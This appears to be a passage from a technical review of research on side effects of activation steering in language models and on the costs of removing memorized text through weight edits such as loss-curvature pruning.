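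The typical math loss of 10 points is a rough estimate. Raj used only 64 questions, so each one is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 cases had a loss that was statistically distinguishable from zero. All the cases used the same questions, so averaging over cases doesn't remove the error that comes from which questions were chosen. The perplexity result is based on much more data, 32,768 predicted tokens per model, and the loss grew steadily with the strength of steering (a rank correlation of 0.82). It therefore seems safe to conclude that abilities outside the limit suffered, even though the size of the math loss is less certain.

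A plausible reason steering harms math more is that a math problem requires a chain of written steps, while the three protected tests compare a few ready-made answers. The steering vector acts on every step, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

### Steering against prompting

A system prompt compared well with steering the refusal feature, but that test covered only one prompt and one feature. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to bring a given concept, one of 500, into the model's answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

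They tracked eleven side effects, one of which was fluency. Five measured ability: whether the answer was relevant to the question, whether it followed checkable instructions, and scores on MMLU, competition math and a set of language-understanding tasks. The other five measured safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, whether harmful requests succeeded, and whether the model refused harmless ones. They converted each change into a fraction of that measure's range and averaged all eleven.

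On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. A-PSR, one of the best methods, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by adjusting activations at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with side effects averaging 11% and 12% of the measures' ranges, respectively.

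In a separate test on the larger model, with 50 concepts and English questions, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41, compared with 1.08 for the prompt. It also lowered relevance more, by 0.20 compared with 0.04 on the same 0-to-2 scale. A developer who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce may reasonably accept that loss of relevance. The strength of steering can also be adjusted, unlike that of a fixed prompt.

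Giving all eleven measures equal weight is debatable, since few people care equally about fluency and social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each whether any method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. No method did in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, these figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. So someone who cares about only one or two abilities might find a steering method that beats prompting.

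The choice of layer may have put steering at a disadvantage. Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller Gemma model and 48% of the way through the larger. Raj's best layers were all between 35% and 70% of the way through. Raj studied different models and behaviors, but tuning the layer might have helped some methods, at least on the smaller Gemma. It would not have helped A-PSR, which already acts at every layer.

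Part of the prompt's advantage may be that a model can ignore an instruction irrelevant to a multiple-choice question, but can't ignore a fixed vector.

In a smaller experiment, some weak interventions slightly raised the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores. Reversing the vectors eliminated those gains or turned them into losses. If weak interventions had only a generic effect, reversing them should have made little difference. So, at least at low strength, a vector's direction affects abilities it wasn't meant to change.

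### Keeping attention on the right words

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study a form of steering that acts inside attention heads. They propose a mechanism for the damage it causes and a way to repair it.

At each position an attention head computes a query, a vector that represents what to look for, and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The score for position j is q·kⱼ/√n, where n is the length of the vectors in that head (the number of entries). A softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that sum to 1. Query steering adds λr to the query, with r the steering vector and λ its strength, so the score for position j changes by

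λ(r·kⱼ)/√n

If every position's score changed by the same amount, the shares wouldn't change, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. The relative shares of two positions j and m depend on the gap between their scores, which changes by λ r·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√n.

A small change in the gap between attention scores can have a large effect on where attention goes. In a math problem, for example, the token for a price might score 7 points above each of 200 unimportant tokens and receive about 85% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap to 5 points, the price token's share falls to 43%.

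Attention is similarly concentrated in real prompts. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. They found that steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, more so at higher strengths.

An obvious fix is to remove from r every direction along which keys differ. That protects ability but also largely eliminates the steering effect, because this form of steering works by changing attention in the first place. The repair is therefore more selective:

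1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and identify the focus and tail tokens for each head.
2. Collect the differences between focus keys and tail keys, and find the few directions that account for 90% of their squared size.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector.
4. Do this only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the focus–tail gap most, and leave the vector unchanged in the others.

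Steering can still move attention among the focus tokens, which probably causes most of the remaining effect, though the researchers haven't shown this directly.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over four ability tests was 59.6 without steering, 26.6 with ordinary query steering and 55.5 with the repair. The repair hardly changed steering's effect on the target behaviors. On a scale from 1 to 4, for instance, the power-seeking score was 1.83 without steering, 2.55 with steering before the repair and 2.51 after it.

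Removing part of a vector also shortens it, so the repair might have worked only because it weakened the steering. Luo and colleagues tested this with a truthfulness vector. In the table, "risky heads" are the 20% of heads that the repair changes, and "ability" is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Intervention | Truthfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary steering in all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
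| No steering in the risky heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Shorter vectors in the risky heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Repaired vectors in the risky heads | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The vectors in the last two rows have the same length and almost the same effect on truthfulness, but ability differs by 26 points between them. This comparison is better evidence about what causes the damage than the philosophy feature could provide. For this kind of steering, most of the harm comes from particular directions and is not an inevitable result of steering strongly.

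The errors fit the proposed mechanism. On 100 math problems, 11 answers under ordinary power-seeking steering included a false claim that the problem left out information. One such claim was that the cost of a pizza was unknown, although the problem gave it. With the repair, there was one such answer. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with ordinary steering and 70% with the repair, so these false claims could account for at most about half of the accuracy lost under ordinary steering.

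A quarter of the 4,000 prompts behind the repair came from GSM8K, which is also one of the tests. This overlap probably matters little, because prompts from a single other domain worked about as well, the repair also helped on three tests that supplied no prompts, and GSM8K still had the largest remaining loss, 8.6 points. A more serious limitation is that the repair applies only when steering changes queries. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP blocks, and nobody has yet developed an equivalent repair for that. The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini acted on the residual stream, so misdirected attention may have caused some of its damage, but this is a guess.

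### What a fair comparison needs

Luo and colleagues also tested contrastive activation addition, Raj's method, on the same Llama model that Raj used. GSM8K fell from 75.2% to 14.0%, and HellaSwag from 70.5% to 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%. Raj's interventions at the 3-point limit mostly kept HellaSwag within 3 points. The studies differ in several ways, most notably in how they chose the steering strength. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that changed the target behavior most, without regard to ability, while Raj capped the loss of ability. A figure for that loss therefore means little without the size of the effect on the target behavior. Researchers can compare methods at equal effect, as in the last two rows of the table above, or plot the whole curve of ability loss against effect, as Yang and colleagues did.

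Steering also has to work in the setting where people will use the model. Raj's steering strengths came from two-option questions, and some of the effects vanished when the models wrote freely. On a 0-to-4 scale, steering for and against sycophancy gave average scores of 2.77 and 1.35, compared with 2.29 without steering. But steering toward refusal gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered 2.62, and steering toward hallucination and away from it both gave about 2.08, above the unsteered 1.86. That last result would not justify any loss of ability. In 12 of 288 sets of freely written answers, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens, a fault that a multiple-choice test can't detect.

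Researchers should choose the strength, layer or heads using different questions from those that produce the final score. Raj did this. Luo and colleagues chose some of their method's settings using sensitivity tests that included HellaSwag and GSM8K, then reported results on both. Yang and colleagues chose each method's main strength using the same prompts they used for scoring, and say that this may inflate the results. This affects their comparisons at a single strength more than their full curves.

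Testing a steered model only on new questions of the kind used in tuning can miss damage to other abilities. Raj's math result is one example, and retrieval from long texts is another. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in a text and asked the model to retrieve it while steering it to put its answer in quotation marks. With 1,000 tokens of text, ordinary query steering reduced the share of facts retrieved only from 100% to 99.5%. With 16,000 tokens, it reduced the share from 97.8% to 72.6%, or to 88.2% with the repair.

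## Which other behaviors does steering change, and can that be predicted?

Steering can change behaviors that exams don't measure, such as how often a model asks for clarification or admits doubt, even when its exam scores stay the same. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on one behavior at a time and measured changes across 67 behaviors. These range from using analogies and writing unit tests to showing empathy and declining risky requests.

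### How one entry of the matrix comes about

The result for each model is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. The entry for the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j takes five steps:

1. Compute the steering direction for i by contrastive activation addition, from about 50 pairs of prompts that express or suppress the behavior.
2. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays coherent, and pick five evenly spaced values in it.
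3. At each strength, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. These come from six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and borderline-harmful questions.
4. Have a separate judge model score how strongly each answer shows j, usually from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the 20 scores as a function of strength. The entry is the average slope over the prompts.

If the average slope is 0.1 points per unit of strength and the coherent range is four units wide, steering i across the whole range changes j by 0.4 points. The team reports effects as this total change.

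Noise alone can make an average slope differ from zero, so the team divides each average by its standard error (the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of 96). Each matrix has over 3,000 entries to test, and many would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. The team therefore applies a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted entries to 5%, and sets all other entries to zero. A behavior gets a row only if steering it reliably changed that behavior, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows in the three models.

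The matrix is fairly reproducible. Two versions built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

The judge model's ratings are a weaker part of the evidence. A second judge model from another company ranked a sample of the answers almost identically. But one of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviors, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and agreement with the judge met the team's standard for only four behaviors.

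### Many side effects, one main pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a reliable effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. One of the largest was in Gemma-3-4B, where steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. (Initiative here means volunteering next steps and suggestions nobody asked for.)

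These figures count changes, not harms. A user may be glad of the extra examples that come with more initiative.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from short, punchy answers to initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Steering toward any of several apparently distinct behaviors therefore partly changes the same thing, which is how terse or elaborate the answers are.

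Answer length alone doesn't explain this pattern. Length accounts for at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the pattern remained when the team removed the influence of length from the scores. However, about half of the reliable effects lie mostly outside the pattern, and at least 80% keep their sign without it.

The pattern might come from a shared mechanism for elaborating, or from the steering vectors themselves. If prompts that call for a behavior also tend to call for fuller answers, every vector will partly represent elaboration, just as an "honesty" vector can partly represent length. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explains only 9 to 10% of the variance, so the behaviors vary together much less without steering. This seems to favor the second explanation, but Ong and colleagues did not test the two against each other.

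The number of side effects varies a lot between steered behaviors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering "initiative" changed 36 other behaviors, while steering "harmful-intent detection" changed only 9. Here, harmful-intent detection is something the judge looks for in the answer, namely whether the model infers and responds to possible bad intent, rather than an internal signal. Both vectors were also added at the same layer, so the example doesn't compare an upstream part with a downstream one. It therefore can't show whether detectors are safer to steer than the behaviors they trigger.

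The gap could have more ordinary explanations. Initiative lies at one end of the main pattern, which alone would give it many side effects. Only one of the six prompt sets consisted of borderline requests, so steering harmful-intent detection may have had fewer chances to change anything. The behaviors with the most side effects also differ from model to model.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

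In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering toward each reliably changed the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Of the 182 opposite-sign pairs that could be retested, 174 passed a stricter test of both signs.

When steering A affects B differently from how steering B affects A, no symmetric similarity score can predict both effects. For example, the cosine between the vectors for A and B doesn't depend on their order, so it gives the same prediction for both effects, and one will be wrong.

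Opposite signs are easy to produce once a behavior has separate directions for steering and for reading. Take a space with two dimensions:

| Behavior | Steering direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Steering behavior A or B raises that behavior's own reading by 0.8. Steering A also raises B's reading by 0.6, but steering B lowers A's by 0.6. The cosine between the two steering directions is zero, so anyone using it to predict these side effects would wrongly expect none.

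But asymmetry can't be the main reason similarity scores do badly. If the two effects have opposite signs in 18 to 26% of pairs, and a score gets one of them right in each, it could still predict 87 to 91% of all signs. In practice, raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on held-out behaviors. The best of five variants reached 23%, and the best variant differed between models. Raj also found only weak correlations between cosines and side effects.

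The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the vector's measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. Some developers use low similarity as a safety check for new steering vectors, but these results suggest it offers little reassurance.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replace the cosine with a forecast that treats steering and reading separately. They fit it using only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, whereas measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers.

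1. Run the model without steering and record its activations at the layer where steering would act and at a layer four or five later.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This estimates how a change travels through the layers between.
3. For each behavior j, fit a linear probe rⱼ, a direction along which the later activation predicts the judge's score for j.
4. Multiply the steering direction vᵢ by W to estimate what it becomes at the later layer, then read the result with the probe:

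forecast = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

A positive number predicts that steering i will increase j, and a negative number predicts that steering i will decrease j. Swapping i and j changes both the steering direction and the probe, so the two predictions for a pair can have opposite signs.

The team tested the forecast only on the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably, and whose measured effects it had not used for tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, as a range across the three models and two ways of holding out behaviors.

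| Method | What it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Probe without W | Unsteered answers | 0.22–0.34 |
| Full forecast | Unsteered answers | 0.27–0.39 |
| Same probes on steered activations | Steering the model | 0.27–0.45 |
| Copying the most similar behavior's effects | A measured matrix | 0.32–0.52 |
| Highest score that noise would allow | – | 0.79–0.91 |

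The forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity but still far below the ceiling. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes, because applying them to the real steered activations does little better. Fitting the reading directions to measured steering effects instead raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. The direction that best detects a behavior in ordinary text evidently differs from the one that best predicts how steering will change it.

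To test sign prediction, the team flagged the tenth of entries with the largest predicted effects. The predicted signs were correct for 68 to 78% of these entries, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine gave the correct sign for 66 to 75% of the entries flagged using cosine, which is statistically indistinguishable from the forecast's accuracy. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it needs only a probe for the affected behavior, so it also works for behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

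The flagged tenth also contained only 18 to 23% of the largest actual effects. The predicted sign was right for at least 90% of those. A developer could therefore put some trust in a warning about a large effect, but should not assume that steering is safe when there is no warning.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is affected (34 to 49% of the variance) than on which behavior is steered (5 to 15%). Ranking behaviors by how much they moved under other steering vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. This ranking requires earlier measurements on the same model, but a developer who has them could simply test the most sensitive behaviors every time.

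### Side effects on safety

Unlike the matrix, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) separates good changes from bad ones by using tests where one direction is usually better. It applies five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination or bias, then measures the effects on the other areas it tests. The hallucination tests cover contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts, and the bias tests cover stereotyped answers and agreement with toxic statements.

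They summarize side effects as the square root of the average squared change in score, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. The table gives this in percentage points, averaged the same way across models. The social behaviors are sycophancy, favoring particular brands, posing as human and encouraging the user to keep chatting.

| Area measured | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
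|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviors | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In every cell, harmful changes made up more than half of the total. The averages are small partly because the steering was weak. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and steering against hallucination hardly reduced invented facts in the Gemma and Qwen models. For hallucination, the share of the gap closed was smaller than the typical side effect in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. In four of those 13, steering made hallucination worse.

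The low figure for reasoning may also understate the damage. The reasoning tests were multiple choice, like the three tests that Raj protected, so they could miss damage to written solutions. The sycophancy results are even rougher because they rest on 110 prompts and a judge model whose ratings of such behaviors agree only moderately well with people's.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model or the method. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method meant to reduce invented facts also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while another increased them. Steering the same model toward better moral judgment with two of the methods reduced those contradictions but increased both kinds of bias. A developer therefore can't assume that improving one quality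 will improve another, or that a result from one model will hold in the next.

#### Steering only on some prompts

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that changed next-token predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better, but the side effects often more than doubled. They then tried conditional steering, also without the filter. It applied the vector only if the similarity between the prompt's activations and a chosen direction passed a preset threshold.

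For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only minor side effects. It did poorly for bias. The researchers attribute this to bias questions resembling the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, which made steering switch on too often. Their detector scores don't fit this explanation very well. The detectors for stereotyped answers had an average F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for those that detect invented facts. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Something other than detector accuracy may also be to blame, such as the bias vectors having little benefit.

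Conditional steering did not remove the side effects either. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against contradictions still weakened refusals, worsened moral judgment and greatly increased agreement with toxic statements. The model runs unchanged when the condition isn't met, so these side effects must come from prompts that triggered steering by mistake.

### Screening SAE features in advance

A developer who steers with sparse autoencoder features has thousands to choose from and can't test them all. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) examined whether easily computed statistics could identify the features with fewer side effects. Duan steered with 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

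Duan uses two measures, stability and collateral spread. Stability measures how consistently a feature shifts the model's predictions across different texts. For each text, Duan records the change in the scores of all possible next tokens, then computes the absolute cosine between that change and the average change. Stability is the mean of these values, and it equals 1 if every change lies along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

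A regression used predictors including how closely other features' directions crowd a feature's own, which features tend to be active alongside it, and how strongly its direction acts on the output. It predicted how many later features would change, with rank correlations of 0.38 in Gemma and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other models. The regression did better than predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

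For a more practical test, Duan ranked features left out of the regression, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking and steered them on new texts.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
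| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The ranking helped on both measures only in GPT-2 small, and its result there for collateral spread is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The 26% reduction in spread in Llama is the most encouraging result for a larger model. But even the "clean" features in Llama had a stability of about 0.2, so their effects still pointed in quite different directions from one text to the next.

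The general procedure transfers between models better than any single predictor does. Crowding best predicted collateral spread in GPT-2 small, while the strength of the direct effect on the output was the best single predictor in Pythia and Llama. Even within Llama, replacing the set of 32,000 features with one of 128,000 changed which measure the screening improved. The regression also has to be trained on features already steered in the same model, whereas the forecast by Ong and colleagues needs no steered examples.

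Collateral spread also measures damage only indirectly. Steering a feature for French should change later features for French, and those changes are counted like any others. Duan did not test whether steering features with low spread also does less harm to abilities such as math.

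## What is lost when memorized text is removed?

To stop a model from reciting passages from its training data, perhaps because they are private or under copyright, developers often change its weights rather than steer it. The harm to its other abilities depends on how much of the mechanism behind recitation they share.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, concluded that much verbatim memorization relies on a model's general language abilities. They used Pythia models, whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. Starting from one checkpoint, they trained a control copy and a treatment copy on almost the same text. The treatment copy's text also included a few new passages, repeated at regular intervals.

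Later checkpoints, which predict text better, memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. The models also usually memorized real passages better than the same passages with their tokens shuffled. This suggests that they don't simply store lists of tokens, since the order shouldn't matter if they did.

The team then looked for what triggers a recitation. They gave a treatment model the opening of a memorized passage and replaced the residual stream at one position and layer with values from an unrelated text. They found no single trigger to block. Many recited tokens did not depend on the opening. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the parenthesis it closed. Where tokens did depend on the opening, the information was spread over several positions and often came from the middle layers, which represent more than the exact words.

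A third experiment measured how much of the work general-purpose weights do. In models with 160 million weights, the control copy correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens without ever having seen the passages. For the other tokens, the team copied activations from the treatment model into the control and counted how often the control then produced the memorized token. They did this for each MLP block in three ways: copying the block's output, copying only its input so that the control's own weights had to process it, and copying neither. The share of the block's contribution that the control's weights could reproduce is

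(success with input − success with neither) / (success with output − success with neither)

If the success rates were 25% for input, 5% for neither and 40% for output, the share would be (25 − 5)/(40 − 5), or 57%. The measured share was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and MLP blocks. In a few early layers it was about 30%, so those layers probably hold more of the memorized information.

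This is good evidence that recitation uses ordinary components, but weaker evidence that a memory can't be separated from them. The two copies had nearly identical training, so a block in the control would perform most of the same function even if the memory were stored in a small, removable change to the weights.

Huang and colleagues also tested existing removal methods on a small model, GPT-Neo 125M. After two kinds of fine-tuning, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56% when the team also tried variations of those prompts. Switching off neurons prevented recitation more reliably but often made the model repeat itself. The team concluded that recitation is intertwined with general language ability, and that suppressing it without making the model worse would be very difficult.

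### Loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a separation within the weight matrices rather than between components. Their method depends on the shape of the loss, the number that training is meant to lower.

Take a trained model and move its weights a small distance ε in some direction, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. Near a point where training has settled, the loss rises by about

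½cε²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If c is large, a tiny change does noticeable harm. If c is close to zero, the loss is flat and the change hardly matters.

For a single memorized passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because even a slight change to the relevant weights breaks the recitation. But when curvature is averaged over many texts, directions that only a few texts use have lower curvature than directions that many texts use. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 500 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for all the others. Its average curvature is 0.05. Another direction has a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is 2, which is 40 times as high.

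Low average curvature is therefore a sign that a direction is used narrowly, and memorization is only one kind of narrow use. A direction that serves a rare skill would also have low average curvature, as would one that nothing uses.

### How the edit works

Computing the curvature exactly would take a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large for a language model. The team used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix. For a matrix W that turns an incoming activation a into an output Wa, the edit goes as follows:

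1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. At each position, record a and the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the output changes.
2. Average the products aaᵀ into a matrix A and the products ggᵀ into a matrix G. These are covariance matrices (without the usual step of subtracting the mean). A describes the patterns typical in the inputs, and G describes which changes in the output affect the loss.
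3. Find the eigenvectors of both. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives the average squared size of the activations or gradients along it. Call the eigenvectors of A v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, and those of G u₁, u₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, ….
4. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of eigenvectors. The piece for uᵢ and vⱼ reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
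5. Keep the pieces with the most curvature until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. At a threshold of 60%, the edit would keep the first pair and delete the other three.

Merullo and colleagues used that threshold on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers and public training text. They edited two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. Their method finds the directions without a list of memorized passages, but they used about 500 such passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

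### What the edited model could still do

They tested the edit on about 500 other memorized passages from the training text, checking whether the model could continue a 64-token prompt with the exact next 48 tokens. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that had not been used to design the edit, checking the last eight tokens of each.

The table includes two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The SVD edit also deletes parts of weight matrices, but it chooses the parts that contribute least to the matrix itself and ignores curvature.

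| Method | Recites training text | Recites unseen quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit suppressed far more of the unseen quotations than BalancedSubnet did. But the SVD edit suppressed about as many as the curvature edit, so these figures alone don't show that curvature is the right way to find memorized text. The case for curvature is stronger in the 1-billion-weight version of the model, where 27.7% of quotations remained after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

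Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell by about 17%. This is a noticeable loss of general quality, but far from a collapse.

Exact matching also makes the removal look more complete than it is. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", which is correct except for the added word "London". It still recited the preamble to the US Constitution. Counting any continuation at least 75% similar to the original raised the figures to 8.8% for training text and 23.8% for quotations.

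The effect on other abilities varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the source text is in the prompt) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions (the model must know the fact) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One GSM8K problem shows what went wrong in math. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? The original model worked out that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same reasoning, word for word, up to the final sum, which it gave as 20 + 80 + 160 = 220.

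The edited model set up the right sum but calculated it incorrectly. Some pairs of answers differed more than this one, so the example doesn't show how much of the fall in GSM8K scores, from 67.5% to 44.7%, came from arithmetic errors. Other scores are also consistent with such errors. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a test of multistep arithmetic. On the harder exam set MMLU-Pro, it fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in math but hardly changed in computer science (26.1% before and 26.3% after).

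The gains in logic deserve more caution. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but the team's example of a corrected mistake is not evidence of better reasoning. The original model evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as True. The edited model correctly answered False, but only by luck, because its working groups the terms incorrectly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as True.

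### Why arithmetic suffered

In the toy network, damage came from changing a mechanism that several wanted behaviors needed. The curvature edit, by contrast, kept the directions that the most inputs depend on, but it still damaged skills that rely on the same narrowly used part of the weights as memorized text.

The activations support this account. In the edited layers, arithmetic problems activated low-curvature directions more, relative to high-curvature ones, than ordinary text did. The pattern for open-book questions was closer to that for ordinary text. Ranking the tasks by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much performance they lost. The differences are a matter of degree, however. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, for example, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature was only 23% more active on memorized text than on ordinary text.

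Factual recall shows a similar pattern. The edited model did almost as well as before on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but its accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate because it is based on results from an earlier OLMo model.

These results don't prove that arithmetic and recitation use the same directions. The edit deleted a very large number of flat directions at once, and some might be used only to recite a poem and others only to add. In that case, arithmetic got worse because the edit was coarse, and a finer one could leave it intact.

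The results for BalancedSubnet point toward coarseness. It reduced recitation of training text to 6.0%, yet the model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K, compared with 44.7% after the curvature edit. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the model scored 76.6% after BalancedSubnet and 64.8% after the curvature edit, down from 78.0%. A method can evidently remove memorized passages without removing a third of a model's math performance. But BalancedSubnet avoided some of the damage by removing less, since it left most of the unseen quotations intact. It also suppressed recitation crudely, as the model often just repeated the word "measure" when given the start of a memorized passage.

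The text used to measure curvature might also matter. If only one sampled token in a thousand involves arithmetic, a direction used in every sum will have low average curvature. A developer could protect that direction by including more arithmetic in the sample, but this might also protect some of the memorized text. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explanation of the method from Goodfire, where the team works, suggests training lost skills back in after the edit. It also acknowledges that the method is "not yet mature" and can be heavy-handed.

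Merullo and colleagues also mention that some flat directions might hold precise and sophisticated structure for calculation rather than memorized sums. Their experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the edited model's errors would look much the same either way.

### How far does this revise the 2024 conclusion?

The curvature edit shows that a developer can suppress much of a model's recitation while leaving its logical reasoning and reading of supplied texts almost unharmed. This contradicts the strongest reading of the 2024 work, which is that suppressing recitation would make the model worse at everything. It is consistent with the 2024 experiments, because Huang and colleagues measured whole attention and MLP blocks, not the directions within them.

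Recitation may depend on general language machinery even if that machinery doesn't depend on whatever the model added in order to recite. For example, in *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with some wrong answers in the training data that the models had to memorize. A model could memorize a wrong answer without working out who Adam's mentor is. Yet when the team removed information about the mentor from the residual stream, the model became worse at producing the memorized answer too.

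So damage to reasoning can harm memorization. But the harm done by removing a memory depends on whether removing what is specific to that memory damages reasoning. The curvature edit tests something closer to this.

The kind of text memorized seems to affect how much general language ability is lost when it is removed. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple stories and repeated 100 of the sequences 128 times. In one version these were ordinary stories, and in the other they had random tokens attached. The researchers then tried two methods of locating the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switching them off. Both methods did more damage to general language ability when the repeated material was ordinary stories. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that training tends to store such memories in features that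 general language already uses.

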